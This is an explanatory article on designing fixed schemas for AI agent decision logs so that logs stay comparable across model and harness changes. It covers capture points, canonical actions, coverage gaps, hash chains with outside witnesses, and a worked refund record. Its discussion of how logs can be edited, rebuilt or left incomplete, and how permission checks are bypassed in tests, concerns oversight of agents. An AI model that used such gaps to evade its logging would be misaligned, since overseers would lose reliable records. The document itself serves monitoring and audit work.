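# Fixed schemas for recording AI agent decisions so that logs stay comparable over time

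## What is a decision log, and when are two logs comparable?

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop so that the model can act through tools such as a database search, an email account or a payment system. During a task, an agent makes many choices, such as which tool to use, whether to ask a person for help and when to stop. A decision log records such choices, with one entry for each. Organisations use these logs to monitor their agents, answer complaints and reconstruct failures, which often involves comparing one month with the next or a new model with the previous one. Two logs are comparable only if their entries follow the same rules. These rules make up a schema, which specifies the fields of an entry and their types, permitted values and meanings. With a fixed schema, an organisation decides these rules in advance, along with which choices to log and when the software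 records them.

On its own the model can do rather little. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, describes it as text in and text out: the model answers one prompt and stops, keeps no memory between calls, and can ask for a tool but cannot run one. The harness does the rest. It is the software around the model that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. (Some engineers keep "harness" for the loop alone and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding", but products such as Claude Code and Codex use the word in the broad sense.)

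Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. An agent's log also reflects both, because the model makes the choice but the harness usually writes the entry. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging methods sit inside the agent's own software. A change to the model or the harness can therefore alter the log.

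Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 refund requests a month. For each one, it can pay, refuse, or escalate the request to a person. At the end of June, the shop replaces the agent's model with a newer one. Some months later, the manager needs to plan staff hours and asks whether the agent escalates more often than before the change. The shop has a log for the whole year, so the manager should be able to find out by counting the escalations in it.

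### From a line of text to a structured record

In general computing a log is a loose thing. Honeycomb's *How Are Structured Logs Different From Events?*, from a vendor of monitoring software, defines it as a collection of messages, usually with a timestamp, which may or may not have anything to do with each other. Programmers often write these messages as sentences for other people to read. One from the shop might look like this:

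```
2026-06-12 14:03  Refund for order 5512 (40 EUR) looked unclear, passed to Dana
```

A person understands the line at once. A program that has to count June's escalations has a harder time, because the next entry may read "sent to the support team" and the one after it "Dana will check". Here is a structured record of the same event:

```
{
  "time": "2026-06-12T14:03:00Z",
  "order": "5512",
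  "amount_eur": 40,
  "outcome": "escalate"
}
```

Now the count is a query on one field. According to Google Cloud's documentation, users can query and index the individual fields of a structured entry, but can only search unstructured text for a string. Structured fields also tend to change less across software updates. The software vendor Airlock promises that the fields in its logs are stable, but warns that the wording of free-text messages may change in future versions. After such a change, a search for "passed to" could stop finding anything.

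The schema for this record would list the three permitted values of "outcome" and define each one. For example, "escalate" means that a staff member makes the decision instead of the agent. OpenTelemetry, an open project that maintains common formats for monitoring data, publishes schemas of this kind as tables that give each field's name, type, meaning and some sample values. The sample values for its evaluation label field include "relevant", "correct" and "pass", so two teams that both follow the table could still choose different words.

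Real agent logs fall between the two forms. Wang and colleagues call them semi-structured because the logging framework fixes the identifiers and the types of operation, while user questions and model messages remain free text. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) instead describes raw agent logs as flat text without standards, which failure analysis tools cannot use until someone converts it.

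### Events and decisions

The structured record above still describes only an event. From it a reader learns that request 5512 went to a person at 14:03, but cannot learn whether the agent had any alternative. If the shop allowed the agent to pay out no more than 30 euros, then paying was out of the question and the escalation was close to forced. With a limit of 100 euros, the agent could have paid and did not. A count that lumps these cases together mixes the shop's rules with the agent's behaviour. A decision record keeps them apart, because it also contains the option set (the actions open to the agent at that moment), the information on which the agent acted, and the versions of the system involved:

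```
{
  "time": "2026-06-12T14:03:00Z",
  "order": "5512",
  "options": ["pay", "refuse", "escalate"],
  "information": {"amount_eur": 40, "limit_eur": 100, "receipt": "missing"},
  "outcome": "escalate",
  "model_version": "A",
  "schema_version": "1"
}
```

Decision logs are older than today's AI agents. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that chose which news article to put at the top of the MSN homepage. It logged each choice as four values: the context *x* (such as the reader's location), the action *a*, the reward *r* (a click or no click) and the probability *p* with which the system had picked that action. The probability lets an analyst estimate how some other selection rule would have performed, which a list of clicks alone would not allow. The analyst takes all the logged choices that the other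 rule would also have made, divides each reward by its *p*, adds up the results and divides by the total number of logged choices. A click on an article that the system showed one time in four then counts as four clicks, which makes up for the times when it showed something else.

Agarwal and colleagues also found two ways such records go wrong. Some systems stored the context as a reference to a database entry, which another process later updated, so analysts worked with values the system had never received. And when MSN's editors locked a breaking story in place, typical systems logged the editors' article and lost the algorithm's own choice. The remedy was to record the context, action and probability at the moment of choice. The shop has the same problem if its records only link to the customer's account. If the account gets a fraud warning in September, anyone who reads the June record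 in December will see a warning that the agent did not have.

For office software, the trade publication TechTarget draws the same distinction between an audit trail, which records what happened, when, and who approved it, and a decision trail, which also preserves the available evidence, the rule that applied and what the human reviewer saw. Its main example is hiring, where a recruiter may approve a candidate after reading only an AI summary of the interview. A log of the approval doesn't show what the summary left out. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) finds a similar gap in OpenTelemetry, whose traces record the order and timing of operations but not the alternatives to a decision, and proposes a Decision Event Schema to fill it.

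Solozobov concedes that a neural network holds no separate list of the alternatives it considered. The harness can therefore record what the agent "could have done" only as the set of actions it left open. Papers disagree on whether to add the model's written reasoning. *AgentTrace* (2026), a logging framework, includes the agent's deliberations in its records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) records the action that the model proposed, its observable outcome and the sources it drew on, among other things, but leaves the reasoning out, partly because reasoning text varies between model providers and versions. Leaving it out seems better for comparisons over time, since a field whose content changes in character with every new model is hard to compare. An investigator trying to explain a single failed run may well prefer to have the reasoning.

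### Who compares what

Operators, such as the shop's manager, mostly compare the periods before and after a change. Anthropic describes teams as "flying blind" when users complain that an agent has got worse and the team has no way to check. It recommends a fixed set of test tasks. In one of its examples, an agent handling a refund must verify the customer's identity, pay out no more than 100 and send a confirmation. Such tests hold the requests constant, which a log of live traffic cannot do, but they don't measure how many real customers ended up with a member of staff in July, which is the figure the manager needs. Operators may also want to compare the parts of one system. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) proposes a record they could use to find which agent's arguments human reviewers reject most often.

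An auditor compares decisions with rules, in this case each payment or refusal with that day's refund policy, and needs more than outcomes to do so. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a record of outcomes would miss the cases in which the system intervened, for example by changing the input to a tool or escalating to a human. In *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI in clinical coordination, auditors read the context the agent saw, its proposal, the critique of that proposal and the action that followed.

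Incident investigators start from one bad outcome, such as a 4,000-euro refund on a 40-euro order, and compare the run that produced it with ordinary runs. This is difficult because the records can be very long. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

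*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 64,380 runs of coding agents from 126 pairings of a model with a harness, all on the same benchmark of real software issues. Runs with fewer errors solved more issues in 47 pairings and fewer issues in 48. Someone with logs from only one pairing could have mistaken either result for a general rule.

### Format, meaning and coverage

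Two logs are comparable for a given question if a reader can read the fields of both in the same way, those fields mean the same thing in both, and both logs captured the same kinds of decision in the same proportion. To see how each condition can fail, suppose the shop's agent behaves the same in June and July. It pays 700 requests, refuses 200 and escalates 100 each month, so the right answer to the manager's question is "no".

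The format fails first, because the shop installs a new release of the harness along with the new model. The new release writes "action: handoff" where the old one wrote "outcome: escalate", so the manager's query finds 100 escalations in June and none in July. A count of zero is implausible, so people usually notice this fault quickly, and a small translation program can repair it. The repair takes much more work when the logs come from many sources. Ma and colleagues found no common format across 43 harnesses and needed 45 parsers, programs that convert one log format into another. They then compared the automatic labels with 500 steps that people had labelled by hand, and had to leave one agent out of part of the analysis because the software could not classify 65% of its actions.

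A difference in meaning is harder to notice because every value looks valid. Suppose the new harness keeps the old field but records "escalate" whenever the agent sends a message to staff. This adds 50 cases a month in which the agent only asks a question and then settles the request itself. The log shows 100 escalations for June and 150 for July, so the manager hires someone, even though the increase comes entirely from the changed definition.

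Developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, found that AI providers count input tokens differently. Some providers include cached tokens (text kept from an earlier call) in the number of input tokens, and Anthropic does not. A request with 10,000 input tokens, 8,000 of them cached, would appear in the same field as 10,000 under one convention and 2,000 under the other. This distorted cost calculations. No existing test covered the fault, and a developer found it by reading the code. Similarly, Ma and colleagues did not compare absolute numbers of turns between two harness designs, because a turn is one call to the model in most harnesses but a whole stage in those that work through a fixed series of stages. Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that putting records from different sources under the same type does not establish that they mean the same thing. Within a single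 system, the corresponding requirement is measurement invariance, which means that the same behaviour produces the same record in every version of the system.

Coverage is the share of the agent's decisions that reach the log. If an engineer discards half of the payment records in July to save storage, the log holds 350 payments, 200 refusals and 100 escalations. The escalation rate is then 100 in 650, or 15.4%, compared with 10% in June. If the engineer had discarded half of all records instead, the rate would have stayed at 10% and only the number of logged escalations would have changed, dropping to 50. If the manager divides by the 1,000 requests in the shop's order system instead of by the number of log entries, missing payments don't affect the escalation rate, but missing escalations still do.

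Such gaps are often deliberate. Open Policy Agent, which despite its name is a rule engine that other programs use to check whether a request is allowed, has two settings that create them. Its manual for this function, *Decision Logs*, includes a sample rule that drops the log entry for every allowed request of a certain type. Anyone who took the remaining entries for the full record would conclude that the engine always denies such requests. The other setting caps the number of entries per second and drops the excess, so the losses fall in the busiest moments, when the mix of requests may not be typical. When the engine erases a sensitive field, such as a password, it lists that field in the same entry, so a reader can tell that it was removed. A dropped decision leaves no entry to hold such a note. The shop can therefore work out its coverage only if it knows from elsewhere how many decisions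 the agent took, so it first has to define which points in a run count as decisions.

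## At which points in an agent's run should a decision be recorded?

Before the shop can count decisions, it has to define its decision points and capture points. A decision point is a situation, defined in advance, in which the agent must choose among options, such as an open refund request. A capture point is a place in the software where a program records the choice. A refund decision usually passes several possible capture points between the model's reply and the money reaching the customer's bank account, and different facts are available to record at each one.

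### One refund, six capture points

Suppose a customer wants 140 euros back for a jacket, and the shop lets the agent pay out up to 100 euros without approval. The run starts with a model call, in which the harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and the list of tools, and the model replies. A record at this point can include everything the model received, including the list of tools, and the exact model that answered. It also covers replies without a tool call, such as a refusal, but not what happened afterwards. Model calls don't match decisions one to one. The model may look up the order in one call, read the returns policy in another and propose a payment only in a third. A newer model that needs fewer calls would therefore leave fewer records for the same refund.

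The proposed tool call is the model's request for the harness to run the payment tool for 140 euros. Recording it captures the agent's choice before any rule or person has altered it, in a form that a program can count. Records of proposed calls leave out refusals, because a refusal needs no tool, and they can't show whether the customer got the money.

At the permission check, software compares the 140 euros with the limit and holds the payment back. The record can include the rule, its version and the verdict. In *Faramesh*, a design for a system that authorises agents' actions, Fatmi (2026) explains that a log of completed payments is a poor substitute. Such a log doesn't show whether a rule allowed the payment, no rule existed, a person approved it or the check failed. The permission record is also incomplete, because it still reads "permitted" if the bank later rejects the transfer.

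The payment now waits for Dana's approval. A record made at this point can hold what she saw, what she decided and when, but recording only here misses every refund the agent settled alone. In Faramesh, the system adds her approval to its stored state and runs the permission check again before releasing the payment, so one refund can leave two permission records, a "defer" followed by a "permit". The wait can also time out, and unless the record gives the reason, a timeout can look like a refusal by Dana.

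Once she has approved, the refund agent hands the job to another agent that makes the transfers. The record of this handoff can name the sender, the receiver and the task. Wang and colleagues found that existing logging methods cover individual model and tool calls well but capture exchanges between agents less consistently. If both agents record the handoff, their records need a shared identifier to show that they belong together. Otherwise, the shop might count the jacket as two refunds.

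When the run ends, the harness can record the final outcome, the number of steps and the reason for stopping, such as a finished task or a step limit. This record alone doesn't show whether the agent paid at once or only after a blocked attempt. A crashed run may leave no closing record, but it is easy to spot if the harness also writes an opening record for every run.

The choice of capture point can change the totals. Suppose that the agent proposes 760 payments in June. The check allows 700 of them and blocks 60, and the agent escalates those 60 together with 40 requests it found unclear. Staff approve 70 of the 100 escalated refunds, and the agent refuses the other 200 requests. The shop then has three figures for June's payments:

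| Capture point | What the shop counts | Payments in June |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed tool call | Payments the agent asked for | 760 |
| Permission check | Payments allowed without a person | 700 |
| End of run | Refunds that customers received | 770 |

The schema has to fix one capture point for each kind of decision. If the old harness recorded payments at the proposal and July's new harness records them at the permission check, recorded payments fall by about 8% even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. For questions about the agent's behaviour, it is usually best to record the call when the agent proposes it, because no rule or person has changed anything yet. The harness can add the verdict and the outcome later under the same identifier.

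The schema should also specify when each record is written. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for agent logs, requires fields for the agent's identity, the action and the outcome. In a vendor's blog post, Cowper (2026) objected that software could meet the draft's requirements and still write every record after the run had ended. Such records would show what the software reported afterwards, which may differ from the information it had when it acted. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), another draft, requires separate timestamps for when an action is completed and when it is captured, so a reader can at least see a delay between them.

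### The agent, the harness or a gateway as recorder

The agent, the harness, or a gateway can write these records. A gateway is a separate program that tool calls must pass through to reach the outside world.

Agno's *Decision Log*, a documentation page for an agent-building framework, describes a log that the agent writes. The agent receives a tool called "log_decision", and in the sample code the developer tells it to log significant choices, leaving the agent to decide which ones qualify. Agno lists this as the only supported mode. The log doesn't collect tool calls automatically, so Agno advises developers to use separate tracing if they need a record of every event. An entry can include the agent's stated reasoning, the alternatives it says it considered and a confidence between 0 and 1. A recorder outside the agent could not capture most of this unless the agent wrote it down somewhere.

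However, the method is weak for comparisons over time. Suppose the old model logs 90 of its 100 escalations in June and the new model logs 60 of its 100 in July. The log then shows a drop of one third, even though both models escalated equally often. The shop can't correct for this with a fixed factor, because the missing entries are unlikely to be a random sample. For example, a model might skip routine cases and log unusual ones. A stricter instruction to log every escalation would help, but models may differ in how reliably they follow it.

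Agno's log can affect the behaviour it records, because the framework inserts recent entries into the agent's instructions. A logged decision can therefore influence later ones, and a model that logs less would also work with less of its own history.

When the harness writes the records, the model no longer chooses what to include. *AgentTrace* is a Python package of this kind, and the paper on it defines a log formally as

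L(S : E : C) → R

Here S is the surface, the part of the agent's activity that an event belongs to. E is the event's content, C is its context, such as the time and the agent's name, and R is the resulting structured record. R must follow the schema (consistency), keep events in chronological order (causality), match what the agent did (fidelity) and suit analysis with tools from any framework (interoperability).

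The cognitive surface covers the agent's exchanges with the model: prompts, replies and any written reasoning. The operational surface covers the methods (named routines) in the agent's code that carry out its steps. The contextual surface covers contact with outside systems such as databases and web services. In the jacket example, the model's reasoning about the missing approval would be cognitive, the call to the payment routine would be operational, and the message to the bank would be contextual.

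AgentTrace records operational events by wrapping each public method (one that other code may call). The wrapper writes a start record with a summary of the arguments, then runs the original method. If the method succeeds, the wrapper saves any marked reasoning section in the result as a cognitive record and writes a completion record with the duration. If the method fails, the wrapper writes an error record and passes the error on. A successful call therefore normally leaves two operational records.

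This makes the count depend on how programmers divide up the code. If the old harness handled a refund in one method and the new harness uses separate methods for checking and paying, the number of operational records rises from two to four. The wrapper finds reasoning by its markers, so cognitive records disappear if a new model uses markers that the package doesn't recognise. The formal definition solves neither problem, because it describes how an event becomes a record but doesn't list the events that must be recorded.

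The paper calls the package's overhead minimal but reports no measurements of it or of the share of events the wrappers catch. AgentTrace saves operational and cognitive records in a file, but by default it sends contextual records only to a monitoring system, as OpenTelemetry spans (timed records of single operations). An analyst who reads only the file would therefore find no calls to the bank.

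Wang and colleagues compare such designs using ten yes-or-no criteria, which they apply to 16 studies of agent logging. Three criteria cover where a method records: across a whole run, at individual calls to models or tools, or in exchanges between agents and other components. Five cover what it records: the context of the agents involved, inputs and results, figures such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. The last two cover how it records, either from inside the agent's software or by interception at a boundary. A "yes" means only that a method records some events of that kind, so two methods could meet the same criteria and still record very different shares of those events.

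In these studies, reasoning and permissions appear less consistently than inputs, results and timing, which software can record directly from the run. Among the open-source tools in the survey, those for logging are the most mature. MLflow, Langfuse and Arize Phoenix, for example, trace and monitor runs. Fewer tools organise the logs afterwards, and those have no common intermediate format.

A gateway can stay in place when the shop replaces both the model and the harness. AgentSight, another system in the survey, needs no gateway. It reads the agent's traffic with the model through probes at the encryption layer and in the core of the operating system. But outside recorders usually lack the agent's context. A gateway in the shop would receive a request to pay 140 euros, but no information about the other tools available to the model or the photo of the jacket that the customer had sent.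 Only a few methods, such as Agent Execution Records, combine information from inside and outside the agent.

To answer the manager's question, it is best to record decisions mainly at the harness, which has the list of options and can also record refusals. A gateway that stays unchanged through July can provide a second count of payments. If the harness shows a drop in payments that the gateway doesn't, the manager should suspect the new harness before concluding that the agent has changed.

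Wang and colleagues suggest that future loggers could record in more detail when they detect suspicious behaviour. This would save storage and help investigators, but it would make logs harder to compare, because unusual runs would leave more records than ordinary ones and a new detector would change the proportions again. The shop could keep the extra detail in a separate log.

### Reducing different calls to one standard action

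Even with a fixed capture point, the same action can arrive in different forms. Fatmi gives three example requests to deploy a payments service: an English sentence, a call to a tool named "deploy" and a call with the action "release". Faramesh turns each into the same canonical action representation, a standard description of the action, before it decides whether the action may run.

The conversion first extracts the parts that matter for execution and discards the agent's justification and reasoning. It then fills in default values, replaces synonyms with terms from a fixed vocabulary and puts the fields in a fixed order. Finally, it computes a hash of the result, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. In this form, the jacket refund might look like this:

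```
actor:        refund-agent
target:       payment system
operation:    refund
resource:     order 5530
parameters:   {amount: 140, currency: EUR}
blast radius: one customer
context:      {environment: production}
```

"Blast radius" is the extent of what the action could affect. Faramesh then returns "permit", "defer" or "deny". The result depends only on the canonical action, the policy and the state of the system, so the same three inputs always give the same result. If the shop lowers its limit from 100 to 50 euros in July, it can therefore run June's stored actions through the new policy, without running the agent again, and count how many payments the new limit would have held back. The manager can then separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the model.

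Fatmi tested the design on artificial requests covering eight types of action. A generator produced six variants of each request, for example by reordering the parameters, writing "prod" for "production" or leaving out default values. All 10,000 trials in a determinism test produced the same hash. On one desktop-class machine, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than 9.61 milliseconds.

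These results support the claim that the record need not depend on how an agent phrases a call, but they don't show that the unit of count is independent of the implementation. Someone has to write the conversion rules, and the test used only the kinds of variants Fatmi had planned for. Suppose the shop's new harness has a tool called "credit_customer" that takes amounts in cents. Until someone adds a rule for it, the jacket refund may appear in the log as an unknown operation or as a refund of 14,000 euros.

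The number of records also depends on how tools divide work into calls. One payment tool may send the money and notify the customer in a single call, while another needs a separate call for each step. Faramesh creates one canonical action for every executable action, so the same refund produces one record with the first tool and two with the second. Fatmi also tested repeated calls by sending 1,000,000 duplicates of one action through 64 parallel workers. The action never ran twice, and every request got the same decision. This protects the shop from paying a customer twice, but a log with one entry per hash would not show how often the agent tried.

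The conversion may lose some differences between actions. Fatmi points out that a delivery notice and a mass advertising email can use the same sending tool, and argues that a log of tool calls can't show the difference. Canonical actions can show it only if the purpose appears in one of the seven fields. Since the conversion drops the agent's justification, the harness would have to supply the purpose in some other way.

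Finally, the conversion rules can change, and a Faramesh decision record contains the policy version but not the version of these rules. If the shop adds a payment method field in August, the same refund gets a new hash, and the record doesn't show why. Adding a version label for the rules would solve this. It would still be better for the shop to count refund requests, which exist independently of any tool, and use canonical actions to describe what the agent did within each request.

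### Decisions not to act

A log of actions leaves out the cases in which the agent chose to do nothing. Without June's 200 refusals, the escalation rate would be 100 in 800, or 12.5%, instead of 10%. If the new model pays 800 requests, refuses 100 and still escalates 100, the rate calculated from the log would be 100 in 900, or 11.1%. The manager would see the rate fall from 12.5% to 11.1%, even though the agent escalated 10% of requests in both cases.

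Formats built around actions have this gap by design. Emirdag requires exactly one record for each "material action", such as a transfer of money, a contract or access to protected data. A refused refund might qualify, because the definition also includes decisions that materially affect a person's interests. But an agent that should have asked Dana a question and didn't has taken no action. The outcome field allows five values, including "completed", "failed" and "reversed", but none covers an option the agent passed over. Faramesh has the same limit because it can only judge actions an agent proposes.

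The remedy is to write a record each time the choice arises, whatever the agent then does. This was easy for the Microsoft system that chose news articles for the MSN homepage, because every visit required a choice. It is harder to say when a choice arises for an agent. The refund agent, for example, could ask a person for help at any step. If the harness wrote "did not ask" after every model call, a run with twelve calls would produce twelve such records and a run with six would produce six, so a model that needed fewer calls would seem to pass up fewer chances to ask.

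It is better to tie the decision point to facts that don't depend on the agent, such as a missing receipt or an amount above the limit. The harness can check these facts in the order system and record at the end of each request whether the agent asked for help. Suppose 120 requests arrive without a receipt in June and the agent asks about 48 of them, while in July 90 arrive and it asks about 36. A log of only the agent's questions would show a fall from 48 to 36. With a record for every request missing a receipt, the manager can see that the agent asked in 40% of cases in both months.

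This works only for situations that someone thought of in advance. For example, no decision point will exist for forged invoices until someone discovers one that the agent failed to question. Wang and colleagues warn that later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence that the logger omitted during the run. The shop can reduce the risk by keeping the full model calls for a random sample of requests, which staff can search when they discover a new kind of omission. For choosing what to keep permanently, Wang and colleagues propose removing one type of record at a time and testing whether the analysis still works.

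### Finding records that are missing

Records can go missing even at a well-chosen capture point, depending on how the software handles failures. In AgentTrace, the agent keeps running if logging fails, so it can make a payment without leaving a record. Faramesh blocks or postpones the action if the permission check fails. This helps keep the records complete but changes the results, because an outage of the check would make the agent appear to pay fewer refunds that day. If the outage is recorded, the manager can exclude those hours.

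Sequence numbers are the simplest way to detect a lost record. If the log contains records 416 and 418 but not 417, record 417 is missing. Emirdag numbers every record and groups the records under an agent identifier that stays the same when the operator changes the model, so the numbering can continue through July's replacement. But if the harness assigns numbers when it writes to the log, a decision that never reaches the log leaves no gap, so the harness should assign the number when the request arrives. Losing the newest records also leaves no gap, since no records follow them.

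Fatmi measured coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid authorisation, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation and 0.9987 with deliberate attempts to bypass the check. He attributes the shortfall from 1 in normal operation to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose. These were artificial workloads in which the test software generated every attempt, so the total was known, whereas a shop has no such total for its real agent.

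The shop can compare its log with a record that someone else keeps. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026), a draft on access to data, proposes comparing the data source's own activity counters with the receipts that a gateway has written over the same period. For refunds, the payment provider might list 690 for a month and the shop's log 685. If 680 match, 10 appear only at the provider and 5 only in the log. The 10 may be payments that bypassed the harness, and the 5 may be transfers that failed.

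Doğru adds two results for items that fit none of these groups. The shop can exclude an item for a stated reason, such as a member of staff having made the refund by hand, or mark it as indeterminate if the evidence is inconclusive. Sorting items this way is more useful than a simple pass, because 10 missing records can matter a great deal if they all fall in the week after the new model arrived. A payment provider has no list of refusals, so the shop has to check those by comparing its log with the requests in the order system.

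Neither check reveals whether someone edited a record afterwards. To detect such edits, many proposed agent logs use a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the record before it. For example, *halo-record*, an open-source package for recording agents' actions, inserts the previous record's hash into each new record, puts the content into a standard form and computes the new hash from the whole. The first record contains 64 zeros in place of a previous hash. If someone later changes a refund from 140 to 40 euros, the stored hash no longer matches the record, and anyone with the file can detect this by recalculating the hash.

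The chain can also raise false alarms when the schema changes. According to the project page of *waxseal*, a library for such chains, one production system added fields to the content it hashed without marking the new version. Every old record then failed the check, as though someone had tampered with the whole history.

A more basic limit is that the operator can rebuild the chain. If the shop deletes 20 embarrassing records from a file of 1,000 and recomputes the later hashes, the remaining 980 form a valid chain. halo-record therefore offers an outside witness, a party that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the witness has stored the count of 1,000 and the matching hash, the shortened file won't match them. Help Net Security's August 2026 article *Halo-record* notes that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers. Brian Kuan, who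 wrote halo-record, told the outlet that the package's users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. He also pointed to July's intrusion at Hugging Face, where investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

halo-record describes the comparison with the witness as a check of completeness, but that claims too much. The witness can expose the removal of records that existed when it last stored a count. It can't detect a record that the shop deleted before that moment, or a decision that the software never recorded. If the new harness fails to record one refund in ten from its first day, the chain will be valid and the witness's count will agree with the file. The fault will show up only when the shop compares the log with its order system or the provider's list of payments.

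## Which fields does a decision record need?

Once the shop has fixed its capture points, it has to decide what the harness writes at each one. If a record holds too little, the manager can count escalations but can't find out why their number changed. Extra fields can make records harder to compare, because a later release of the harness may fill them in differently.

Solozobov's Decision Event Schema is a good worked example because it defines every field and explains each group's purpose. He designed it for systems that combine a statistical model with business rules, such as fraud checks on payments. In those systems, the model software logs predictions, the rule engine logs rules and the monitoring tools log timings, but nothing links the entries that belong to the same decision. His schema puts all three in one record per decision.

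### Six groups of fields

Solozobov starts from the ways records lose value over time and uses each group of fields to counter one of them.

| Field group | Contents | Decay it should resist |
|---|---|---|
| decision_context | Type of decision, trigger, inputs, software environment | Content staleness: the logged context no longer matches what the system received |
| decision_logic | Model, rules or policy applied, and the output | Schema drift: the logged path no longer matches the live logic |
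| decision_boundary | Other systems that fed into the decision or use its result | Coverage erosion: the log covers less of the process as more systems join it |
| decision_quality_indicators | Confidence, quality of the inputs, risk level | Metric erosion: quality measures become inaccurate or disappear under work pressure |
| human_override_record | Whether a person changed the result, who and why | Override accumulation: interventions become so routine that reviewers stop noticing them |
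| temporal_metadata | Time, sequence number, hash chain | Ground truth delay: it takes longer to learn whether the decision was right |

A decision record needs a version for every input, so that a reader can tell which edition of the refund policy the agent received. Each part of a confidence score needs the date it was last calibrated. The override group needs the time between the system's output and the person's action, because a reviewer who approves a refund after four seconds probably didn't read the case.

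These fields only help if people fill them in properly. Solozobov concedes that filling in his schema can become a formality, like any other paperwork. Dana could type "ok" as her reason for every approval, and each record would still pass validation.

### Required fields, conditional rules and tiers

Every record must contain ten fields. The schema version, decision identifier, decision type, kind of logic and output describe the decision. A yes-or-no field shows whether a person overrode the system. The timestamp, sequence number and hash chain show the record's place in the log, and the evidence tier shows its level of detail.

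The values of these fields determine what else the record must contain. A detailed record of a model's decision needs a block about the model, and a detailed record of a rule-based decision needs a list of the rules the system evaluated. A hybrid system's record needs at least two of the blocks for models, rules and policies, and a note on how the system combined them. Detailed records also need a risk level.

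The rules on human overrides apply to every record, however brief. When a person overrides an automated decision, the record must contain the system's output, the person's output, the time, the person's role or pseudonym, and a reason. When there is no override, the two outputs and the override time must be absent, so that a missing value means nobody overrode the decision rather than that the harness failed to record it.

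The evidence tier sets how much detail a record contains. Solozobov estimates 200 to 500 bytes for a lightweight record, 2 to 5 kilobytes for a "sampled" one and 5 to 20 kilobytes for a full one. Systems use the sampled tier for decisions that cross a threshold, such as a high risk level or low confidence, not for a random sample of decisions.

Such thresholds make it hard to compare logs over time. Suppose the shop writes the longer record whenever the model's confidence falls below 0.7, which happens in 200 of June's 1,000 requests. The new model is more confident, so in July it happens in only 80. The manager now has detailed records of two sets of requests, each picked by a different model, and can't tell whether missing receipts have become more common. The tier field at least shows that the share of longer records has changed.

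The shop can avoid this by writing a full record every time. A thousand 20-kilobyte records a month take up 20 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. The tiers are meant for much faster systems. Solozobov considers full capture infeasible above roughly 100,000 decisions per second, a figure he did not measure but extrapolated from other researchers' benchmarks.

A record is final once the software has computed its hash. If the shop learns in August that the customer behind a June refund had lied, it adds a new record that refers to the original decision's identifier. The June record still shows only the information the agent had in June. In August, there has been a month longer for such findings to arrive for the June refunds than for the July refunds. The manager can compare the two months fairly by counting only the findings that arrived within 30 days of each decision.

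### A complete record of one refund decision

Order 5512 is the 40-euro request without a receipt that the agent passed to Dana on 12 June. Under Solozobov's schema, a full record of that decision could look like this, with the identifiers and hashes shortened:

```
{
  "schema_version": "0.3.0",
  "decision_context": {
    "decision_id": "7d2f...",
    "decision_type": "shop:refund_request",
    "trigger": "customer message",
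    "inputs": [
      {"input_id": "order-5512", "input_type": "external_data",
       "input_value": {"amount_eur": 40, "receipt": "missing"},
       "input_source": "order system",
       "input_version": "2026-06-12T14:02:51Z"},
      {"input_id": "refund-policy", "input_type": "policy",
       "input_value": {"limit_eur": 100},
       "input_source": "policy file", "input_version": "7"},
      {"input_id": "message-1", "input_type": "human_input",
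       "input_value": "hash:4b7d...",
       "input_source": "web form", "input_version": "3"},
      {"input_id": "options", "input_type": "shop:option_set",
       "input_value": ["pay", "refuse", "escalate"],
       "input_source": "harness", "input_version": "2.4"}
    ],
    "environment": {"configuration_hash": "9c1e...",
                    "deployment_id": "refunds-eu"}
  },
  "decision_logic": {
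    "logic_type": "ml_inference",
    "model_inference": {
      "model_id": "A", "model_version": "A-2026-03-18",
      "feature_vector_hash": "c05a...", "prediction": "escalate"},
    "output": "escalate"
  },
  "decision_boundary": {
    "upstream_decisions": [],
    "downstream_consumers": [
      {"system_id": "staff-inbox", "contract_version": "2",
       "boundary_contract": {"failure_mode": "retry"}}]
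  },
  "decision_quality_indicators": {
    "data_quality": {"completeness": 0.75,
                     "known_issues": ["no receipt"]},
    "decision_risk_level": "low",
    "threshold_alerts": []
  },
  "human_override_record": {"override_occurred": false},
  "temporal_metadata": {
    "event_timestamp": "2026-06-12T14:03:00Z",
    "processing_duration_ms": 8200,
    "sequence_number": 416,
    "hash_chain": {"previous_hash": "51d0...",
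                   "current_hash": "e83b...", "algorithm": "SHA-256"},
    "evidence_tier": "full",
    "retention_policy": {"minimum_retention": "P6M"}
  }
}
```

Some of these fields suit classical models better than agents. A feature vector, for example, is the list of numbers a classical model takes as input. A language model takes text, so the harness stores a hash of the whole prompt in that field instead. The record has no confidence score because the shop has no calibrated measure of its agent's confidence. Completeness is 0.75 because the agent had the order, the policy and the customer's message but not the receipt, which is three of the four inputs it should have had.

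Suppose Dana pays the refund two hours later. The schema seems to allow two ways of recording this. The shop can treat her decision as an override and keep a single record. The "output" field, which holds the final result after any override, then changes to "pay", and "escalate" moves to a field for the original output. Or the shop can write a second record for Dana's decision, with "human_decision" as the kind of logic and a link back to the agent's record.

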